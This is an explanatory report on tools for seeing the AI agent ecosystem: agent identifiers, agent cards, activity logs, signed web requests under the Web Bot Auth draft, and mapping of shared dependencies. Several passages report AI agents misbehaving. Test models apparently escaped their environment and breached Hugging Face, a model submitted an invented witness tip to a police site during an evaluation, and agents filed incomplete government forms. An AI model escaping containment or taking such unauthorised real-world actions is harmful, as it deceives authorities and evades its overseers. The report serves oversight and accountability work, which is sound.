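# Agent identifiers, activity logs and tracing standards as ways to see the AI agent ecosystem

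## What does visibility into AI agents mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using outside tools and services with little human direction. Visibility into AI agents is information about who uses them, and where, why and how. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defined the term this way and argued that governing agents depends on this information. The information is hard to get because a single task often runs through several companies' systems. Each company records only its own part, if anything, and nobody has a record of who depends on whom. Researchers and engineers have proposed building such a record from identifiers that agents carry, logs of what agents do, and tracing standards that link one call to the next.

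Most agents now on the market run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes how such an agent works in a loop. The model plans the next step. Software around the model turns the plan into an action, such as a web search or a payment. The result goes back to the model as input, and the loop starts again. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent, whereas Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree.

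The loop also makes agents' activity harder to record. The developer of an ordinary program can usually list in advance the services it will call, but an agent's calls depend on what the model outputs along the way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, points out that the tools an agent could use may differ from the tools it did use. A list of permissions is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did.

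### One booking, several companies

Suppose a travel agency offers a booking agent, and a customer asks it for a flight to Lisbon. The agent sends the request to a model provider, a company whose servers run the language model. The model returns an instruction to look up fares, so the agent sends a message to the airline's agent, which replies with seats and prices. Once the customer agrees to a fare, the agency's agent calls a payment tool. Between these steps, it repeatedly calls the model provider because it needs the model to decide what to do next.

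The airline's agent also runs on a model from the same provider. The airline has never told the agency this, and the messages between the two agents don't reveal it.

The example is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues talked to a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connect their agents to other agents. Most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. But customers' own agents were starting to use company services. Freight operators already had agents that negotiate rates and book carriers, though these mostly dealt with humans on the carriers' side.

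Several kinds of party take part in the booking. The user gives the instructions. The deployer runs the agent, either for its own use or to offer to users. Here the agency and the airline are both deployers. The tool provider operates an outside service such as the payment system, and the host supplies the computers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which one agent's parts are divided among companies that do not control each other. One company can fill several roles, as when a model provider owns its data centres.

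| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The customer | The conversation, the ticket, the charge | Which models, tools and other agents took part |
| Deployer | The travel agency | Its agent's inputs and outputs, including every call to the model, the payment tool and the airline's agent | Anything behind those calls |
| Deployer | The airline | Messages from the agency's agent, and its own agent's calls | The customer's conversation with the agency; the agency's model provider |
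| Model provider | The company that both agents call | The text and time of each model call, and the account that made it | What the agents do between calls |
| Tool provider | The payment company | The payment request and the account behind it | The rest of the task |
| Host | The owner of the data centre | Which customers rent its machines, and how heavily they use them | What the work is for, unless it inspects its customers' data |

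The table lists what each party could see, which is more than it keeps. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store inputs, to respect its users' privacy.

The model provider has both the agency and the airline as customers, so it holds the one fact that the agency lacks. But it has no particular reason to connect the two accounts, because the agents don't send their messages to each other through it. At most, the text of those messages appears in separate model calls. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an observability gap, in which the model provider sees model calls and accounts but not the outside actions, while whoever is on the receiving end sees the actions but neither the model nor the account.

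In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and establish which credentials the agent had touched. The company still did not know which model was behind the break-in. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An intruder is an extreme case, since nobody expects it to identify itself, but the same problem arises with operators who mean no harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. The company receiving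 the requests can see all the traffic but cannot link it to the account that caused it.

### Why the agency's records understate its exposure

A dependency is a model, tool, agent or host that an agent needs to do its task. The agency can list three from its own records: the model provider, the payment tool and the airline's agent. The agency's exposure to a dependency is what it would lose, or could no longer do, if that dependency failed.

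Now suppose the agency opens an account with a second model provider and sets its agent to switch over whenever the first one stops responding. On paper, the agency now has almost no exposure to the first provider. Then the first provider goes down. The agency's agent switches as planned and asks the airline's agent for fares, but it gets no reply because the airline's agent also relies on the first provider. The agency cannot sell the ticket. Its log shows that the airline failed to respond, so anyone reading it would probably blame a fault at the airline.

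This is a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. The agency is exposed to the model provider directly through its own calls and indirectly through the companies it relies on, but its records cover only its own calls. Any estimate of exposure it makes from those records is therefore a minimum. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a view of these connections that showed an application's direct connections first, then those of the second and third degree.

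The available evidence suggests that two companies are fairly likely to share a model provider without knowing it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found that almost all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If three providers split the market equally, two companies choosing independently would pick the same one a third of the time, and more often if the shares were unequal. The Index covers a selection of products and does not measure their traffic, so its data cannot be used to calculate the odds for a particular agency and airline. Reid and colleagues also expect companies that deal with each other to rely on the same few providers. They add that a deployer cannot influence or observe this unless a shared agreement requires disclosure.

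Sharing can also happen one level further down, among hosts. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and counted 93 minutes in which all three had problems. That count seems to treat OpenAI's problems as continuous, but Xinhua (2026), in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, reported that OpenAI fixed a first fault after 34 minutes and had a second period of errors later. A company that used one of the three as a fallback for another may have found that both had problems at once.

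It remains unclear why the Claude, Grok and ChatGPT outages overlapped. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed its outage on a data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". The technology news site ITPro reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceX. A shared host could explain why Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. It would not obviously explain the ChatGPT outage, which OpenAI attributed to a routing error. ITPro also cites a suggestion on social media that people locked out of the other two may have crowded onto ChatGPT. That would be a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, rather than a common-mode failure. The timing may also have been partly chance. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and a customer trying to choose a safer fallback cannot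 find out which explanation is right.

Agents that share a model can also share its mistakes, as Chan and colleagues warn, and these can be harder to notice than outages. If a model update caused both agents to confuse the day and month in certain dates, the agency's agent might request the wrong day and the airline's agent might misread the request in the same way and confirm it. Using different models helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues, whose work Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

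### Identifiers, logs and traces

Three kinds of record could help the agency. An agent identifier is a mark or credential showing that an agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. With one, the airline could tell whose agent was asking for fares. An activity log is a stored record of selected inputs, outputs and actions, such as the fare request and the payment. A trace links the operations of one task to show which caused which, so an engineer can follow the customer's request to the model call that led to the payment.

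None of these reveals the shared model provider by default. The airline would have to include the provider's name in one of the records and let the agency, or someone acting for many companies, read that record.

Visibility in this sense differs from explainability, which Chan and colleagues describe as whether one can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. A record can show that the agency's agent booked the 9th and not the 10th, when it did so and through which airline, even if nobody knows why the model chose the 9th. In practice people mix the two. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* treats dependency maps as part of explainability, and reports that governance experts often value "decision traces" above logs because they include the model's written reasoning along with its tool calls. That reasoning can be useful evidence, but it is not always a faithful account of how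 the model reached its output, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) acknowledge in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It is also mostly irrelevant to finding out who depends on whom.

### Investigating an incident and mapping the ecosystem

People want records of agents for two purposes, which call for different data. One is to find out what went wrong in a particular case. Say the customer arrives at the airport and discovers that the ticket was for the day before. The fault could lie with the agency's agent, the airline's agent, the data the airline's agent received, a tool, or the communication between them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists all of these, along with deliberate sabotage by another agent or a tool. Two agents can also exchange a correctly filled form and still disagree if their companies attach different meanings to the same field.

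An investigator needs detailed information about one task. Ezell and colleagues ask for the prompts, the outside information the model received, its reasoning, its outputs and its actions, all timestamped. They also want the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, and details of each tool, down to the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Much of this is private, so they suggest that public incident reports include redacted logs and that companies keep the full logs for investigators who request them.

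Model providers may also keep records for only a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers. If a traveller finds the mistake six weeks after booking, the model provider may no longer have a copy.

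The other purpose is to map the ecosystem. This requires a little information about a very large number of companies: which providers each one relies on, for how much of its work, and whether it has a fallback that doesn't ultimately depend on the same provider. The map must be updated whenever a company changes supplier, but it doesn't need details such as the customer's name or the date of the flight. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join the records of one event across companies, and "population-scale monitoring gap" when each company can watch its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. A complete record of the Lisbon booking would repair the chain for that booking but would not narrow the monitoring gap.

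The largest attempt at a map so far, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), uses no agent records. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in over 13,000 documents. After filtering, the resulting network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, each running from a supplier to an organisation that depends on it. Some of these are the indirect links that the agency is missing. In one entry, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

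The entries look reasonably accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could not check the sources for four, and one entry had the wrong status. Coverage is the bigger weakness. They acknowledge that the map leaves out private deals, and it is densest around the big model providers, where the search began. It would probably miss a travel agency that opens an account with a model provider and pays by card, because the agency wouldn't announce it. The map also doesn't measure how much work passes along a link, so even if it included both the airline and its provider, it wouldn't show how many bookings would stop if the provider stopped operating.

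## What measures have researchers proposed?

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They start with deployers, which can already see their agents' inputs and outputs. They count model providers as deployers too, since most agents run on a model that some company serves.

### Agent identifiers and agent cards

An identifier extends the older idea of a watermark, which marks text, images or audio as AI-made. An identifier could also mark an action, such as a payment. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is.

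An identifier's form depends on the output. An image could carry a hidden watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove it, and a request to a payment tool could carry an extra line in its header. Chan and colleagues suggest mainly marking significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold. For example, the travel agency's agent might identify itself when it pays for the Lisbon flight but not when it looks up an airport code.

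The identifier on that payment could be visible to the bank, the airline, the payment company, or any combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to spot problems that arise between agents. Who can see an identifier largely determines whether it helps with dependencies, because the travel agency can't learn anything about the airline from an identifier that only the bank can read.

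The simplest identifier would show only that an AI agent is asking the airline for fares. A unique identifier would let the airline pick out this agent from thousands of others and report it if it misbehaved. Unique identifiers probably require cryptography, since otherwise anyone could copy them.

An identifier alone is only a label, so Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with further information. They based it on the documentation some developers already publish about their models and data.

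| Part of the card | What it could list | What the airline's card might show |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results, past incidents, and dependencies, such as whether the model is an adapted version of another | Which model the agent runs on |
| The particular agent | Its goal, permissions, tools, lifetime, sector and human oversight, and whether a user or another agent created it | That it can sell tickets but not issue refunds |
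| The people and companies involved | The user, the developers, the host, and the tool providers it can use | Which data centre and payment company it uses |

With a full card from the airline, the travel agency could have discovered the shared model provider before the outage. But the card lists what an agent can use, not how heavily it relies on each item or whether it has a fallback. Chan and colleagues give an example of a different use, in which a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches its identifier to its card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. They add that a fuller card is more intrusive and takes more work to analyse, so the amount of information should depend on the risk of the activity.

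### Real-time monitoring

In real-time monitoring, a deployer checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. This doesn't require a stored log, which appeals to business customers with confidential data. A messaging app, similarly, can delete an abusive message as soon as someone sends it without keeping a copy of the conversation. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies already offered certain customers live abuse checks without logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons.

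Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool or a cap on usage. It can also catch patterns across several agents, such as possible collusion when the prices set by different sellers' agents begin to move together. If one agent attempts an unusually large transaction, the deployer could pause the transaction until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious card payments.

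Because monitoring leaves no stored record, it is much less useful for building a lasting map of dependencies. A monitor might detect that hundreds of agents had stalled at once, but without saved details, nobody could later work out which provider they had in common. A model provider could help by keeping daily totals of each customer's calls and deleting the text, though those totals would themselves be a small activity log.

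### Activity logs

Activity logs can range from occasional summaries to a complete record of an agent's behaviour, which a regulator might demand in a high-risk setting. Besides inputs and outputs, they can cover the model's reasoning, its use of memory, and changes to the agent. More detailed logs cost more, require more expertise to interpret, and reduce privacy further.

Logs can save space by recording only significant actions. This could suit an accident investigator, but it would work poorly for mapping dependencies. A log that contained only the purchase of the Lisbon ticket would omit the routine model calls that the purchase depended on.

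Chan and colleagues also argue that some logs should be kept for a long time, because some harms take years to appear. They imagine a company that tells an agent to keep hiring the people who will contribute most in the long run. If the agent is biased, each rejection may look reasonable on its own. The bias might become clear only when someone compares years of decisions, perhaps from many companies. Anthropic's 30-day default would be far too short. The harm may also outlast the agent, since a user can replace it with another that has the same instructions and memory. An investigator would then have to treat the logs of both agents as a single history.

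They come closest to dependency mapping when they suggest that researchers combine logs to model how a malfunction might spread through a network of agents. They don't explain how to match one company's log entries with another's.

### Agents that no deployer serves

Some people run agents themselves, using downloadable models on their own or rented machines, so no deployer can add identifiers or keep logs. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to reach such agents.

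Researchers have proposed two ways to get operators to adopt agent identifiers and activity logs. One is through hosts, which the researchers call compute providers. Running a very large number of agents takes so much computing power that the host would probably notice, and it could then ask the customer to prove that it had identifiers or logs in place. The other is through tool providers. An agent that can't pay, book or send anything is of limited use, so a bank that refused unidentified agents would give operators a strong reason to identify theirs, even if the agents ran on a private computer. An agent might still get around the refusal by using the bank's website as a person would.

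The law may also limit how far tool providers can go. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won to stop a Perplexity AI agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The judges considered Amazon unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of anti-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. They also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling does not order Amazon to serve agents, but companies that want to turn agents away may have to rely more on technical barriers than on the courts.

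Chan and colleagues warn that both approaches would concentrate power. A few hosts dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if the most useful tools accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if those companies logged far too much or served their users badly. In a market with few deployers, this would also make everyone more dependent on the same companies, and so could add to the shared dependencies that the measure was supposed to reveal.

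To reduce these risks, the researchers suggested starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for the riskiest tools. They also wanted free software that lets anyone add an identifier, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. They called for research on all three measures before any is adopted, including how to limit the damage the measures might do.

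### From identifiers to infrastructure

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, described the identifier in more detail. Each ID would belong to an instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747. An ID for the whole system would be too coarse because instances of the same system can behave quite differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them.

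An ID is only worth checking if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter it on its way to the recipient, forge a new one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Existing technology offers some protection: encrypted connections against alteration, digital signatures against forgery, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output against misuse of a genuine ID. But these measures don't guarantee that the information in the ID is correct. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described it. A dependency map based on IDs would go out of date in the same way.

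The paper's most useful addition for mapping is links between IDs. Suppose a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and each one makes phone calls. If every sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent, the police can trace them all to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also be able to do this using internet addresses, but more slowly.

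An appendix to the paper proposes similar links between companies. If one company builds a product on another's AI system, its ID should link to the other company's ID or include the same information. If the airline had followed this rule, its ID would have led the travel agency to the model provider they shared. However, the paper leaves most details of such chains to later work. The basic contents it suggests for an ID are a description of the system, a database of its incidents, and the links to related instances. The list omits hosts and tool providers, which were on the agent card.

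The paper recommends limited experiments. For example, a service could slow down requests from agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, took a broader view. They compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and argue that agents also need the equivalent of traffic lights and emergency lanes. Some of what they propose has little to do with visibility, such as ways to undo an agent's mistakes. Three ideas do bear on it:

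- **Identity binding** would link an agent to a person or company whose identity someone has checked, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary.
- **Certification** would let an auditor or other party vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can access. This can go badly wrong. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others.
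- **Incident reports** could come from agents as well as people. They may be the only source of information about an agent on a private computer. If thousands of agents reported at the same moment that their counterparts had stopped replying, that would also be a good clue to a shared dependency.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID is useless if nobody else's software recognises it, and that a dominant company might prefer to keep its system incompatible with its rivals'. A bad standard can also be hard to replace. For example, the internet's system for routing traffic has no built-in way to verify the routes that networks announce. This flaw let a Pakistani internet provider accidentally take YouTube down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it within Pakistan, yet networks have been slow to adopt a safer version.

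*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes a legal argument for visibility. Kolt, who also worked on both of the 2024 papers, starts from the problem that people who delegate a task usually know less about how it is going than whoever carries it out. With human agents, the usual remedies are incentives, supervision and penalties. These work less well on software that has no interest in money and may act too fast for anyone to supervise, but software can automatically record its own activity in detail. Kolt wants such records partly because courts need evidence of what caused a harm, and because blame is hard to divide when many companies were involved. Kolt also stresses that monitoring can only identify problems, and that something else has to prevent or punish them.

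### What has been built since

Some of these ideas now exist in working form. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype that gives a permanent ID and a public profile to AI systems that contribute to research. The profile should name the human operator and the base model, including its version. Anyone could count the profiles by model to make a small map of which models AI-assisted science depends on, although the required fields don't include the host or the tools. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry for agents that buy and sell, which gives each agent a random 96-bit identifier.

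In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list IDs for individual agent instances and logs of the full chain of actions as "foundational" controls. They note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logging. But these efforts are largely separate, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers delegation to agents from beginning to end.

### Were these proposals meant to map dependencies?

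These measures were mostly meant to help identify who is responsible for what an agent does. The papers' examples mostly involve scams, malfunctions and attacks, and more recent work focuses even more on responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an identifier may show only that an agent was involved, and proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person who answers for it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls an agent's unique identity an "accountability anchor" and recommends that every AI identity have a designated human owner.

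Investigators trying to establish responsibility can stop once they have found who is answerable. If the airline's agent fails to reply, the airline is answerable to the travel agency, whatever the reason. Mapping the airline's dependence on a model provider also requires identifying that provider, which may have broken no rule. The agent card and the links between companies' IDs could both help with this, but none of the papers explains how to gather the information from many companies and keep it up to date.

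Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to collect data on how companies use AI models. They suggest asking the companies that host models how much each industry uses the models and how many minutes a month the models are unavailable. One aim is to spot critical industries that rely too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers. The proposal isn't mainly about agents and doesn't require agent identifiers. The data could show, for example, that most of the travel industry's model calls go to one provider. But a travel agency couldn't learn from industry totals whether a particular airline used that provider or had a fallback.

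## How do agents identify themselves today?

Few agents on the market have identifiers or cards like those Chan and colleagues proposed. When the travel agency's agent opens the airline's website to look up fares, the airline has to rely on the information that comes with the request. This may be a line of text naming the software, the sender's internet address or, in rare cases, a digital signature.

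The payment company can more easily tell who is sending a request, because the agency has an account there and sends a secret key with every request. But an agent can't set up a secret key with every website it might visit.

### User-agent strings and IP addresses

A web browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short text that names the software and its version, and an agent can do the same. Because the sender writes the text, a scraper could use another agent's name and the website couldn't tell from the string. Meunier and Major (2026) also point out, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that some agents work through an ordinary browser such as Chromium, and their operators want websites to treat them as Chromium so that pages display properly. The same string then has to identify the agent and get the website to treat it as Chromium.

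An operator can back up the name by publishing the IP addresses its agents use. Copying a name is much easier than sending requests from someone else's address and receiving the replies. But many operators rent their servers from cloud companies, which own the addresses. Meunier and Major note that little ties a rented address to the operator that lists it. Buying a block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. Published lists also don't help identify an agent running on a customer's own laptop, because its requests come from the customer's home connection.

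### What happens in a signed request

An agent can use a digital signature to prove a connection to its operator, wherever its requests come from. The operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a standard for signing web requests called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). The standard leaves many choices open, such as which parts of a request to sign. An IETF working group, Web Bot Auth, is settling those choices for automated traffic. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the group's draft.

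Suppose the agency adopts the draft. It publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its website. When the agent asks the airline for a page of fares, the agent's software assembles and signs a short text containing the following items.

| Signed item | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | The airline's website | Stops anyone from reusing the signature at another website |
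| Directory address | The agency's website | Tells the airline where to find the public key, and serves as the agent's identifier |
| Creation and expiry times | Perhaps five minutes apart | Limit how long a copied signature works; the draft recommends 24 hours at most |
| Key fingerprint | A short code computed from the public key | Picks out the right key in the directory |
| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Marks the signature as one of this kind |

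The signature, the list of what it covers and the directory address travel in three extra header lines. The airline's server then goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a saved copy of the agency's directory, and fetches the directory if it has none.
2. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that arrived, and checks the signature against that text.
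4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The server also has to keep track of which website published each key. Say a scammer sends the airline a properly signed request from the scammer's own website, and the airline saves the key. The scammer then signs another request with that key but gives the agency's directory address. If the airline looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the scammer's key, accept the signature and blame the agency for what the scammer does. The agency would have no way to notice, since the airline never contacted its directory.

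If the airline can't reach the directory and has no saved copy, it should treat the request as unverified, which Meunier and Major distinguish from a failed check. They also forbid websites to delete saved keys just because a directory is down. Otherwise a short outage at the agency could leave its agent unable to identify itself across the web. But saved copies eventually expire, so a long outage would still affect many websites at about the same time. A company that hosted directories for hundreds of operators would therefore become one more shared dependency.

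### What the signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds the private key matching a public key on the agency's website. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless, that the customer authorised the booking or who runs the website. A scammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request, then move to a new domain when websites block the old one. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

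Until the signature in the example expires, it is valid for any page on the airline's site and any content sent there, so someone who found it in a poorly protected log could attach it to a different request. The agent can narrow this by also signing the page's address and the type of request. To cover the contents of a form, such as the passenger's name and the date of the flight, the agent has to compute a digest, a kind of fingerprint of the contents, and sign that too. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and requiring one would force agents to hold everything in memory before sending it.

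If a key is stolen, the agency can remove it from the directory, but websites with a saved copy will keep accepting it until they refresh that copy. The draft provides no way to warn them sooner.

Signatures also wouldn't reveal the model provider that the agency and the airline share, because the signed items identify the sender but not the model, host or tools behind it. An operator could add and sign a header naming its model provider, but the draft doesn't define one, so other companies' software wouldn't be built to look for it. A companion draft from June 2026 proposes a registry and a card for agents that sign their requests, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues had in mind.

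### Where the standard stands

The work has moved fairly quickly. Meunier (2025) presented the first two drafts to the IETF's web specialists in May 2025. In a poll at a July meeting on whether to form a group, 120 participants agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work, one disagreed, and six had no opinion (IETF, 2025).

The Web Bot Auth group adopted the current draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is intended to become a standard, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. An earlier version identified an agent by its key. The current one uses the address of the directory, so that an operator can change keys without appearing to be new. Meunier and Major list 11 public implementations for senders and three for servers. These show that programmers can build it, but not how many websites check signatures.

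### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, provides the best available count. It selected 30 agents from 95 candidates, which were found mainly through searches with language models. Each agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, use tools to make changes, and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example with at least 10,000 online searches or a company valuation of at least $1 billion.

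The result was 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. The agency's booking agent would not have qualified, because it does only one kind of task.

Only seven of the 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges. Six openly used strings resembling Chrome's and home or local IP addresses, so their requests looked like a person's. This may not be deliberate, since an agent running in a browser on someone's laptop looks this way by default. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

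It was also uncommon for agents to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of doing so by default. Three agents could watermark the images or other media they generated. The office platforms generally left disclosure to the businesses that used them, so the same product might identify itself as an AI at one company and not at another.

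The researchers relied on public information and on emails with developers, who gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The researchers also didn't test the agents' traffic, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation suggests, and others less. Perplexity, for example, publishes the user-agent strings for its crawlers, but Cloudflare reported also finding undeclared crawlers with generic strings. Operators may have a reason not to identify their agents, because some websites block agents that identify themselves.

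The counts are as of 31 December 2025, eight months before the Web Bot Auth group adopted its draft. Signing may well be more common now, but the Index can't show by how much.

### Identity inside a company

The agency also has to tell programs apart within its own systems. Its agent might need to look up the customer's loyalty points in a database that other programs also use. Many companies give each program a workload credential, a short-lived certificate or token, when it starts running. SPIFFE, an open standard for these credentials, gives each program a name within the company's domain. Because the credentials expire quickly, a stolen one is less useful than a stolen password.

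A workload credential identifies the program but not the customer it is working for. Token exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) can identify both. It is an extension of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. The agent sends the company's authorisation server one token that represents the customer and another that represents the agent. The server checks both and returns a new token that names the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The server can also restrict the new token, for example to reading the points but not spending them. The database can then record that the agent looked up the points on the customer's behalf.

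The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. The agent can do the same work, but the database's log will look as if the customer did it. If someone later disputes how the points were spent, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent or the customer made the mistake.

A token can name more than one agent. If the booking agent hands the lookup to a sub-agent, the new token can list the sub-agent as the current actor and the booking agent as an earlier one. The database should ignore earlier actors when authorizing the request, but it can keep them in its log. These names work well inside the agency because one company assigns them all. The name "booking-agent-3" would be of little use to an airline, and passing the whole list between firms is harder.

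The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a blog series on the identity, authentication and authorisation of agents. Its second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), covers design principles for the systems that manage these identities. Identity is who or what the agent is, authentication is proving it, and authorisation is what the agent may do. A signed request authenticates the agency's agent to the airline, but Meunier and Major deliberately left authorisation out. An OAuth token can carry both the customer's identity and the permission to read the points.

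It also matters what exactly an identifier identifies.

| Identified | In the example | Usual means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The booking agent, version 4 | User-agent string | Who is running it |
| Running instance | The copy that served this customer | Workload credential, if each copy has its own | Which customer it served |
| User | The customer | Subject of an OAuth token | Whether the customer approved this particular step |
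| Accountable company | The agency, as a registered business | Contract or verified account | Which of its agents caused the problem |

A signed request leads to a domain name, which can often be used to find the company behind the agent. It doesn't normally identify a single instance of the agent, because thousands of copies can sign with the same key. A signature is therefore much less specific than the ID for each session that Chan and colleagues proposed. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys for agents they want to distinguish, but warn against tying a key to an individual person, since websites could use it to track that person. Agent Name Service, a proposed directory of agents, would let other companies look agents up by name.

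### Would a signature have helped with a false police tip?

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote as a witness who remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the case page (*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, Novaknown, 2026). It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic's rules for the test barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but not from sending a form.

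The tip was marked as spam, and no one at the police department read it. Anthropic found it on 28 September while reviewing old test records and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

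If the test software had signed its requests with a key from Anthropic's website and the police site had checked signatures, the site could have rejected the tip automatically or labelled it as automated traffic from Anthropic. Anyone who saw the label in July would have known to call Anthropic. After Anthropic contacted the police in October, they and other agencies could have searched their logs for every other request with the same identifier. Novaknown, citing press reports, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August.

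Even if the agent had signed its request, the police might not have seen the signature. Signatures arrive in a request's headers, whereas a database of tips would normally store what people type into the form. Unless the site's software copied the signer's identity into the tip record, an officer who opened the record would have seen only the invented sighting. The tip also went to spam, so a label would have made no difference unless someone checked the spam folder or the software raised an alert.

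The signature wouldn't have shown that the sighting was false. A minimal signature doesn't cover the contents of a form, so it wouldn't have proved that the model wrote those words either. The signature also wouldn't have alerted Anthropic, which already had a record of the submission in its logs but didn't look at it for ten weeks. An early complaint from the police might have led Anthropic to look sooner.

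The police also couldn't have solved the problem by refusing unsigned requests. People reporting what they know about a murder use ordinary browsers, which don't sign requests, and some want to stay anonymous. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine. Most agents in the Index didn't sign their requests, and such an agent would have looked to the police much like another anonymous witness.

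## What does a trace of an agent record?

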